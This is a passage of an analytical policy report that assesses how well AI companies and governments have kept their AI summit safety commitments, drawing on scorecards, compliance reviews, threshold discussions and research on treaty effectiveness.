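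SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it graded, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24 per cent. The study discloses this, and readers can check the published reasoning to see whether G42 was graded leniently. Having someone else score G42's framework would still be better.

### A rubric for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest example of turning companies' promises into a checklist. It breaks the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies accepted in 2023 and 2024 into 30 yes-or-no questions, each using the commitments' own wording. Ten of those companies also signed the Seoul commitments, at the summit or later. The method would be easy to apply to the Seoul commitments, though the paper's results are not evidence about them.

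One commitment was to protect unreleased model weights. Wang and colleagues divided it into three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. They searched the company's own documents up to the end of 2024, with help from an AI search tool, and ignored leaks and press reports. For each question, a company got one point if its documents showed that the answer was yes, and zero if they did not.

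The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The average for model weight security was only 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on it.

Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their most valuable files, but this may only mean that they keep their security arrangements private. They have a legitimate reason to do so, since details such as how a company detects insider threats could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some of the companies hardly develop models of their own, so the promise to protect these files required little of them.

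The stated reason for scoring silence as zero is that companies made these promises in public and have said they support transparency. The rule also treats companies alike, since each can raise its score by publishing more. This makes sense for measuring openness, but a measure of conduct needs a third answer, "unknown", for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept its promise.

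Breaking a promise into questions also gives topics with more questions more influence on the overall score, even when every question counts the same. Seven of the thirty questions concern public reporting, and only three concern the security of model weights. A company that writes thorough reports can score well overall while revealing nothing about whether anybody could steal its models.

When a Chinese company publishes no safety framework, the omission is even harder to interpret. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed separate domestic safety commitments in December 2024. Chinese regulators also require many AI services to pass a security assessment before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication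 without publishing the results. An assessor looking for a public framework would find none and record a failure. "Unknown" is again the fairer mark, because DeepSeek may have tested its models, but outsiders have no reason to take unpublished tests on trust.

### Grades from an expert panel

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave seven experts a file of evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Before the grading, it also sent the companies a questionnaire so they could give their own account, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. One indicator concerns the Seoul commitments directly and four others cover safety frameworks, so a company's overall grade mostly reflects other things.

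| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No framework | D- | D- |
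| Alibaba | No | No framework | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No framework | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No framework | F | F |

DeepSeek's F does not show that it broke the Seoul commitments, because it never made them. The grades for frameworks also show how much discretion the panel had. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D- without having a framework, and according to the index, their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. But DeepSeek works under the same regulation and got an F. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had acknowledged in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) that it scored companies on norms, such as self-governance and sharing information, that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture.

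Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers can't recalculate the index using their own weights, the way they can with Stelling and colleagues' scores.

The indicators also reflect the Institute's own views. They include whether a company answered the Institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the Institute organised in October 2025. When the Institute released the index, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Two of the seven reviewers, Robert Trager and Stuart Russell, had already argued that voluntary promises would not be enough. The grades are best read as the opinions of experts who are worried about the field.

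### Late reports on Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

A company can publish a good framework without following it. xAI's framework included a promise to share the results of its evaluations, but xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's tests. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded thresholds in xAI's February draft. The final framework, published in August 2025, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI can say that it had never formally adopted the draft. Still, an assessor who counts published frameworks would have recorded the August publication as progress.

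Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its first safety report on the model some weeks later. In August, sixty UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over the delay. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the model had gone through its safety checks.

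The lawmakers' letter does not show that Google skipped any tests, because Google could have tested the model thoroughly before release and written up the results afterwards. Google did not explain in its reply why the public had to wait for the report. The question is whether the Seoul text required a report by the day of release.

Clause VII of the Seoul commitments, on transparency, sets no explicit deadline for reports on individual models. Google's own framework also gives the company's critics little support. Stelling and colleagues found that the version published later in 2025 does not commit the company to making evaluation results public.

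The lawmakers had a stronger argument about the purpose of the promise. A safety report is most useful before people start using a model, and people can misuse a release even if it is labelled experimental. The lawmakers could also have cited the White House commitments that Google signed in 2023, which include public reporting on models' capabilities and safety. Google published its report late by any sensible standard of openness, but it did not clearly break a promise in the Seoul text.

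### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3 of the framework removed that commitment. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

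The old pledge, version 2.2, already said that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own model would then add little to the danger. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. Stelling and colleagues scored this older version, so Anthropic's score of 34 per cent does not reflect the change.

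Clause IV contains no exception for a company that is behind or level with its rivals. As Semafor describes it, Anthropic's new policy conflicts with the clause, because it would allow the company to continue in a situation where the clause requires it to stop. But Anthropic would break clause IV only if it developed or deployed a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, and there is no public evidence that it has. A fair scorecard would record that Anthropic has withdrawn a supporting promise and list its compliance with clause IV as unknown.

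Anthropic also explained its reasons at length. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they give their reasons in public, so Anthropic did better on this point than some companies that made smaller changes. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification when xAI replaced a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards with a statement that it "may" share information with outside testers. They also found none when Google DeepMind dropped the names of the three internal councils that oversee its framework, or when it stopped using a numerical threshold, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate, to define a dangerous acceleration of AI research.

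The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, some of them by making the pledge depend on what competitors did. Axios reported that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

One argument for such conditions is that if a careful company stops and a careless one carries on, the world may get the same dangerous model with worse safeguards, and the careful company will have lost its influence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put companies at a disadvantage in this way. But if every company measures itself against the others, one company that lowers its standards lets all the others lower theirs. Clause IV could have guarded against that, because sixteen competitors accepted the same wording on the same day, but it can only do so while they still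 consider themselves bound by it. The British and Korean governments, which announced the commitments, are well placed to ask the companies whether they do.

### Third-party compliance reviews

An independent reviewer with access to the companies' internal workings could settle more of these questions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies hire an external reviewer to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews. Similar reviews are common in finance, aviation and nuclear power.

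Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance as well as measure it. They cite research suggesting that employees do better work when they expect an audit, and that some tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. A good result might also reassure rival companies, which would be useful when several of them decide how much risk is acceptable by looking at what the others do.

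Reviews have drawbacks too. They take up managers' time, and a mistaken all-clear could leave everyone too confident. A reviewer who sees a company's security arrangements may also leak them. One study found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by vetting reviewers, limiting what each one sees and keeping a record of the files they open.

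A review's design determines how much it reveals. In the least thorough version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm reads the company's public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. Such a review would have settled none of the disputes above. In the most thorough version, accountants and specialists examine internal reports, interview staff and inspect technical systems every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Only a review roughly this thorough could establish whether a company stopped when a model crossed its threshold.

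Even a thorough compliance review checks only whether a company followed its own framework. If the company "may" shut a system down under the framework, it complies whether or not it does so. It can also improve its result by weakening the text. Homewood and colleagues therefore distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures.

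The choice of reviewer also matters. Homewood and colleagues, one of whom works at METR, include it among the firms they suggest. More importantly, a company that pays for a review may want a say in what is published. Stelling and colleagues checked whether any company had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and all twelve companies scored zero.

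## Checking whether governments did what they signed

Few people check whether governments keep their summit promises. Anyone can look up whether Mistral published a safety framework, because each company that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish its own. Governments usually made their promises jointly, so if nothing happens, it is hard to say which of the 28 signatories is at fault.

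A few of these promises are still specific enough to test: the scientific report from Bletchley, Seoul's network of safety institutes and thresholds for severe risk, and the UN panel and dialogue that the Paris signatories reaffirmed.

### The scientific report

The UK government, as chair, said the countries at Bletchley "agreed to support" an "international, independent and inclusive" report. Bengio's team published an interim version shortly before the Seoul summit, a full edition in January 2025 before Paris, and a second in February 2026 before New Delhi. In October 2025 the team also released the first of two shorter updates, which Bengio described in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* as a bridge to the next edition.

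Readers can also check descriptions such as "independent". The 2026 edition was reasonably independent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that its writers had full discretion over the content and that the advisory panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations, gave only technical feedback. AI companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind commented on drafts, but the writers decided which comments to use.

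The panel's membership shows how international the report is. It has nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries include Mexico, New Zealand and all of the 28 that first endorsed the Bletchley Declaration except the United States. Bengio confirmed when the 2026 edition came out that the United States had declined to back it.

The United States refused to back the second edition of the report, but this did not break the Bletchley promise, which was to support one report, published in January 2025. The refusal is harder to reconcile with the Seoul statement, in which the US representative joined other ministers in resolving "to work together to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk". American officials could reply that the statement doesn't mention a particular series of reports, and that a different administration signed it. Even so, this is probably the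 clearest case of a government abandoning something it endorsed at these summits.

The British government commissioned the 2026 edition, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and its safety institute supplied much of the secretariat. Most other countries supported it only by nominating one adviser.

The Paris promise on the UN panel and dialogue has a similar record. Both bodies now exist, and SpaceDaily dates the panel's creation to August 2025. But in September 2024, five months before the Paris summit, the UN's members had already committed to creating them. The Élysée statement repeated that commitment.

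### The institutes and their network

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders described a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". By then the United States, Japan and Singapore had followed Britain in launching safety institutes, according to the UK government. Six months later, on 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco and launched the network. Its founding document, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), refers to the Seoul text. Kenya joined the network without having signed that text, and Germany and Italy signed it but are not members in their own right.

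Since then, the word "safety" has been disappearing from these bodies' names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (BABL AI, *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science*), and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which MLex reported under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities and announced that Britain would coordinate the network.

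The network's name has changed, but the same ten members, including the United States, were still in it when it met in Seoul in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The network's output is harder to compare with the promise, because the leaders listed only steps that their cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models, building tests together and monitoring safety incidents. The ministers were a little more definite the next day, when they planned to "collaborate in establishing safety testing guidelines". Members ran joint testing exercises in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 they completed their first guidance document. It advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to perform at its best. The Singaporean, Canadian and French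 institutes also published advice. The French institute recommends that evaluators with little time start with quick tests and go deeper only where those show a signal.

That reasonably fulfills the promise of testing guidelines, although it took two years and no company has to follow them. Measuring what models can do is a large part of the science the leaders wanted to advance, so the network's new name alone does not show that governments have given up on safety. What the network chooses to measure will be better evidence of whether they have. It has said it will pay particular attention to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

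### The missing thresholds

The most ambitious plan governments made at the AI Seoul Summit was to set risk thresholds for frontier AI. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the level at which risks would be severe without safeguards. They named two worrying capabilities: helping someone make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

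Official summaries made the countries' commitment on risk thresholds sound firmer than it was. The UK government announced that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers' paragraph on thresholds does not contain the word "shared". Staff at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, went further. Their *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* states that 27 countries and 16 companies had "committed to setting risk thresholds", when only the companies had done so and the countries had committed to looking for some.

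The OECD's consultation ran until October 2024, alongside an expert survey. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 people invited took part, rating up to 98 statements. Respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that a company should tell the public when a model exceeds one.

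Participants disagreed about the role of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool at all. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may have made thresholds look more desirable than they are, because they never directly asked participants whether thresholds were appropriate.

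At the Paris summit, the British institute and the OECD brought together experts from AI companies, nuclear power and aviation. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the experts discussed an American aviation rule that failures preventing a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Participants pointed out that nobody can calculate such a figure for AI systems, because they keep changing, have many uses and have left little data on past accidents. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The organisers ended with a list of open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

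The Paris statement contains no thresholds, and an expert discussion is not a government proposal. When their survey came out in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit, Schuett and colleagues still found it "unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate". The New Delhi Declaration does not address thresholds. Some signatories have their own. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 calculations to train, but EU lawmakers had agreed on that figure before the ministers met in Seoul.

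Governments continued the work, particularly through the British institute, but the Seoul signatories did not agree on a shared threshold at either of the next two summits. The ministers had described their deadline as an ambition, so no government broke its word by missing it.

### How the University of Toronto scores governments

The best-known method for grading governments' summit promises comes from the G7 and G20 Research Groups at the University of Toronto. They select commitments from a leaders' declaration, define the key words in each, and collect evidence of what every member did in a fixed period. A member that fully complied gets +1, one that partly complied gets 0, and one that did not comply gets −1. The analysts then average the scores and convert the result to a percentage:

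percentage = 50 × (average score + 1)

The percentage is easy to misread. If every member complied only partly, the average score would be 0 and the published figure would be 50 per cent, which sounds as if half of them had kept the promise.

The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) applied this method to a promise about AI. At their September 2023 summit in New Delhi, which was separate from the 2026 AI summit there, G20 leaders promised to "work together to promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The analysts looked for evidence from 11 September 2023 to 19 May 2024.

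The assessors split the promise into two parts, promoting cooperation and furthering discussion of governance. A member scored +1 for doing both, 0 for promoting cooperation without furthering discussion, and −1 for doing neither. Eighteen of the twenty members scored +1, while Argentina and Mexico scored 0. The average was 18 divided by 20, or +0.90, which converts to 95 per cent.

Governments would have found it difficult to score much lower. Under the analysts' definition, a government "promotes" cooperation if it supports an old effort, and a verbal affirmation can count. Discussing governance with other countries also counts as cooperation, so a single meeting on AI rules could satisfy both parts of the commitment. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI by consensus, which the analysts credited as cooperation. Every country in the G20 is a UN member, so after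 that none of them was likely to score −1.

The evidence for full marks includes a good deal of talk. Brazil's entry cites remarks on AI governance that President Lula made while receiving the Spanish prime minister and the Russian foreign minister. The entries for Australia, Brazil and Canada all cite the Bletchley Declaration, so signing that promise to cooperate counted as evidence that a government had kept a different one.

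Argentina's lower mark shows that the analysts still had to use judgement. Argentine ministries helped organise a regional conference that considered guidelines for regulating AI in South America, which looks like a discussion of international governance. The analysts decided that Argentina had not taken "strong action" on that part, although their scoring rules do not require strong action.

The method's strengths are that Raina and Batra applied one written test to every member and gave dates and sources for each mark, which lets a reader dispute Argentina's. The main problem is what the leaders promised. If they had agreed to publish national rules for testing frontier models by May 2024, Raina and Batra could have used the same scale and would probably have awarded far fewer full marks.

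The table applies the Toronto scale to three AI summit promises, using an easy test and a stricter one for each. The marks are illustrative and do not come from the Toronto groups.

| Promise | Easy test | Likely mark | Stricter test | Likely mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: support a scientific report | A report appeared | 100% | The country nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition | 96% (27 of 28 countries) |
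| Seoul leaders: develop a network | A network exists | 100% | The signatory has its own seat in it | 82% (9 of 11 signatories) |
| Seoul ministers: work on thresholds | The signatory took part in some discussion of thresholds | High | The signatories put forward a joint proposal before Paris | 0%, unless they made one in private |

Scores for the report and the network don't fall much under the stricter tests. The score for thresholds depends almost entirely on whether an assessor counts discussion as compliance.

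### What the Nuclear Security Summits did differently

Barack Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits to keep terrorists from obtaining highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Leaders of about fifty countries met four times between 2010 and 2016. Their joint statements, like the AI declarations, were not binding, but many leaders arrived with a specific pledge from their own country, which diplomats nicknamed a "house gift". Ukraine, for example, promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit, and the last shipment left in March 2012, days before that summit opened. Groups of countries later made joint pledges, known as "gift baskets", which others could join.

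Governments reported their progress at the following summit, and outside groups checked it. Two American nonprofits, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, listed the pledges country by country. They found that governments had completed about 80 per cent of the 2010 pledges within two years.

That figure is lower than the G20's 95 per cent on AI, but it is more informative, because a country that still had its uranium had plainly failed. It still needs some caution, because countries chose their own pledges and some pledged things they had already done. Chile, for example, had shipped out its highly enriched uranium before the first summit began. The summit series was also fragile, as Russia's absence from the last meeting showed.

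AI summits have no regular equivalent of the nuclear summits' house gift. A government could promise to pay a stated sum towards the scientific report, to test a certain number of models by a certain date, or to publish its own threshold for severe risk. Governments do announce national projects at AI summits, but no one expects them to report on each one at the next summit, which may have a different subject. The companies' promises in Seoul were closer to the nuclear practice than anything governments promised there.

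Uranium is easier to measure than AI risk, and governments usually control the nuclear material on their territory, while private companies own most frontier models. It is therefore harder for a government to pledge to make a model safer than to pledge to empty a uranium store. But governments can still pledge their own money, staff or laws, all of which outsiders can count.

### Who keeps track now

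The Toronto groups grade the G7 and G20, not the AI summits, and the trackers run by METR and the Midas Project cover companies. In the Seoul Statement of Intent, the leaders said they intended to "report progress" on their cooperation, but did not say when, to whom or in what form.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016, has offered to fill the gap. In the week after the New Delhi summit, it promised to track "past and future commitments made during the AI summit". Its *Building Momentum* says that people must be able to state what governments and companies agreed at each of the four summits and "exactly where we stand on implementation". The organisation planned to discuss achievements so far at two international meetings in 2026, including the UN Global Dialogue.

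The announcement contained no findings, no list of the commitments and no date for a first report, so it would be hard to show that the plan had not been carried out. The Partnership on AI also works closely with companies whose promises it would be tracking. At its New Delhi event, a Microsoft executive gave a keynote and a Google DeepMind employee sat on the panel. These ties matter less for grading governments than for grading companies, but readers would still need to see the evidence behind each grade. They would also need a separate grade for each country, because a single grade for all the signatories would hide the American withdrawal from the scientific report.

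## Working out whether an agreement caused a change

In 1985 a group of European governments agreed in Helsinki to each cut their sulphur pollution by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Emissions fell by 49 per cent over that period across 25 European countries, some of which never signed. For *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Helm and Sprinz (2000) asked policy experts how far emissions would have fallen without international cooperation, and their answers came to about 41 per cent. Emissions would have fallen anyway partly because Eastern European economies collapsed and clean-up technology improved. On these figures, cooperation accounts for about 8 of the 49 percentage points, which a check of compliance alone would not have shown.

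Compliance with an agreement is weak evidence that the agreement caused a change. Ten of the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul have published a safety framework, but some of them might have done so anyway.

### Easy promises and hard ones

Governments keep most of their treaties and rarely punish each other for lapses. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that governments choose which treaties to write and seldom negotiate one they expect to break. They therefore disagreed with several scholars who, in the early 1990s, had taken this record as a sign that countries could make ambitious agreements without much enforcement.

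They illustrated the mistake with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by three-quarters has done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the wrong notes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She doesn't consider that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

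Downs and colleagues argued that most treaties limiting harmful behaviour are shallow, meaning that they require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway. In their view, breaking such treaties brings little gain, so states comply with little enforcement. The researchers did not object to shallow treaties, but they doubted that so little enforcement would work for deeper ones.

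A simple model of a tariff treaty shows why. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains even more if it cheats while the other cuts, so the treaty holds only if a country that cheats can expect to lose later what it gains now. The penalty is a spell of high tariffs on both sides, which has to last two periods to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even if the penalty never ends, the largest cut the two countries can sustain is about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on assumptions about how much governments value the future, but the general pattern is that the more a treaty requires, the more tempting it is to cheat and the heavier the penalty has to be.

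None of the AI summit texts carries a penalty, so on this model the promises that parties keep should mostly be easy ones. The Seoul record roughly fits. Most signatories have published a framework, which takes a company a few months of staff time. Several have since weakened their pledges to stop. Keeping those pledges could mean withholding a profitable model while rivals go ahead, and losing market position as a result.

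Chayes and Chayes (1993), whom Downs and colleagues were criticising, argue in *On compliance* that a party that breaks an agreement has very often not decided to cheat. The text may be ambiguous, the party may lack the money or skill to carry it out, or circumstances may have changed. On this view, clearer wording, practical help and more openness will work better than punishment.

The six original signatories without a framework are a small test of this argument. Ambiguity explains two of them, IBM and Samsung, quite well, since they published documents about AI governance but not frameworks for severe risks. Lack of capacity is a less convincing explanation, because both companies are much larger than Cohere and G42, which did publish frameworks.

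Both sides can be right, because Chayes and Chayes mainly explain why parties fail and Downs and colleagues explain why they succeed. But they lead to different advice. If Chayes and Chayes are right, governments should define "framework" more tightly and help smaller companies write one. Downs and colleagues' explanation implies that this would work for promises to publish but not for promises to halt. The best test would be whether a well-staffed company keeps a clear promise that is costly to keep, because a company that broke it could not blame the drafting or a lack of resources. Clause IV of the Seoul text comes close to such a promise when a company's framework contains measurable thresholds.

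Chayes and Chayes also accept that compliance and effectiveness are different. Members of the international whaling convention fully respected its quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed. Chayes and Chayes still think compliance can serve as a first approximation of effectiveness, provided people remember the difference. Relying on that approximation alone would have been badly misleading for both whales and sulphur.

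### Parties that were going to do it anyway

Even a demanding agreement can seem more effective than it is if the parties that sign it were already planning to act. The clearest example is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Governments that accept it promise to let people exchange currency freely for ordinary international payments, such as paying for imports. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) studied up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Governments that had signed restricted such payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for governments that had not.

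Most of the change behind this apparently huge effect came before countries signed. Among those that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, starting about four years before signature. In those years they already behaved like signatories. The IMF had helped to create this pattern by urging members to lift their restrictions before signing.

von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. The people who take it differ from the others before they swallow anything, so comparing the two groups afterwards says little about the drug. Some of the differences are visible, and a researcher can adjust for them. Others, like a government's enthusiasm for free markets, are not. After adjusting for both kinds, she concluded that signing had little power of its own to constrain governments.

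Beth Simmons, whose earlier estimate von Stein had challenged, replied with Daniel Hopkins in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They accepted that signatories select themselves, but argued that a treaty can both attract willing governments and keep them compliant when conditions get harder. Simmons had estimated that signing made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Simmons and Hopkins calculated that von Stein's method gives 13 points, but they attributed little of the difference to selection. They found that correcting for selection in von Stein's model lowers the estimate only from about 16 points to 13 for a country that last had restrictions a year earlier. They attributed the rest of the difference to other modelling choices, chiefly how to treat the passage of time. When they compared signatories with similar countries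 that had not signed, they found an effect close to Simmons's original estimate.

Two careful teams used the same thirty years of data and reached answers that differ by a factor of two. The Seoul commitments cover sixteen companies and set a single deadline, which provides far too little data for either team's methods.

Simmons and Hopkins point out that a government may change its behaviour before signing a treaty because it intends to sign, in which case the change is partly an effect of the treaty. This argument still matters a great deal for AI. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. Companies are unlikely to have agreed to the summit's commitments at the last minute, so Google probably knew what it was about to promise. If the upcoming summit led Google to publish the framework sooner, the summit deserves some of the credit.

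Simmons and Hopkins also argue that a treaty signature is evidence of a government's intentions because ratification is hard: the government has to assemble enough political support to change the law. Companies signed the Seoul summit text without any similar process, and breaking it does not violate international law. A signature that is easy to give and carries little risk is a poor guide to who intends to comply, which may be one reason why six of the sixteen companies have not done what they promised.

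### What 224 studies of treaties found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to work out whether treaties in general cause change. Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group, describes a ten-year project in which the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured the impact of a treaty among more than two countries. They converted the results to a common statistical scale and pooled the 82 higher-quality studies.

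Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to help in those five fields, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not. It also reports signs that treaties work less well when more countries negotiate them, perhaps because each country's objections weaken the text a little further.

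Some treaties may have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them. If so, selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is, the opposite of the effect von Stein described, because some of the worst offenders sign it.

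The review found that binding treaties mostly fail, but it covers only treaties, so it doesn't show whether non-binding declarations do worse. The studies it covers found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think this may be because negotiating and signing put social pressure on governments, and that this pressure matters more than the legal duty that follows. That gives supporters of summits some hope, because a summit also involves negotiating and signing. But if governments tend to change course shortly before they sign, as they did with Article VIII, a study that measures from signing will include changes already under way, which could also explain the larger effects.

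The result on enforcement is harder for supporters of the summits to dismiss, and the one on transparency should worry anyone who relies on openness alone to make companies behave. Still, the review did not test watchdogs that give companies public grades, which differ from formal reporting procedures in a treaty. Some treaties also appear ineffective because few people have studied them rigorously. Given the review, a sensible starting assumption is that a new international agreement outside trade and finance, with no enforcement, probably changes little unless there is specific evidence that it did.

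### A score for effectiveness

Helm and Sprinz turned the sulphur comparison into a formula that works for any agreement:

E = (actual − no-agreement) / (optimum − no-agreement)

"Actual" is what the parties did, "no-agreement" is what they would have done by the same date without the agreement, and "optimum" is what a perfect agreement would have achieved. A score of 0 means the agreement made no difference, and 1 means it achieved everything it could. The method is now known as the Oslo–Potsdam solution, as in the title of a later article, *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*.

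For sulphur, the optimum was the cut that governments would have made if each had cared about damage to its neighbours as much as damage at home. Helm and Sprinz calculated this at 62 per cent, so the score is 8 divided by 21, or 0.39 with their unrounded figures. The score for nitrogen oxides, which a second protocol covered, was 0.31. Both scores depend on assumptions about how fast damage grows with pollution. Under a simpler assumption, the sulphur score falls to 0.24 and the nitrogen oxides score to 0.11.

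The formula is easy to apply to safety frameworks. The actual figure is the ten of the original 16 signatories that had published one by December 2025. If the optimum is all 16, only the no-agreement figure is missing. Downs and colleagues suggest that such a figure can be roughly estimated either by using the situation at the time of signing or by projecting the earlier trend.

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened. If no other company would have published one without the agreement, the no-agreement figure is 3 and the score is 7/13, or about 0.54. The score is lower if companies would have kept publishing at the earlier pace. Anthropic published in September 2023 and the other two had followed by May 2024, a rate of two companies in eight months. At that rate, nearly five more would have published by December 2025, bringing the no-agreement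 figure to about 8 and the score to 2/8, or 0.25.

The last column of the table also counts the IBM and Samsung documents as frameworks, on the assumption that neither company would have produced one without the Seoul commitments.

| Frameworks there would have been anyway | What one has to believe | Score with 10 published | Score with 12 published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The summits, starting with Bletchley, prompted every framework after Anthropic's | 0.60 | 0.73 |
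| 3 | No company would have followed the first three | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 8 | Companies would have kept publishing at the pace they had before Seoul | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | The same ten companies would have published anyway | 0 | 0.33 |

Within each column, the published frameworks are the same in every row, so the score varies only with the no-agreement figure, which nobody can ever observe. As that figure rises, fewer frameworks can be credited to the agreement, and the score becomes more sensitive to how documents are classified. With a no-agreement figure of 8, a decision about how to classify two documents doubles the score.

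The figure of 3 is the more doubtful of the two estimates. Helm and Sprinz warn against using the position before an agreement as the baseline, because it would have changed even without the agreement. The trend is also uncertain because it rests on three companies. They may have been the keenest, in which case the rest would probably have followed more slowly, or they may have set an example that others would have copied quickly.

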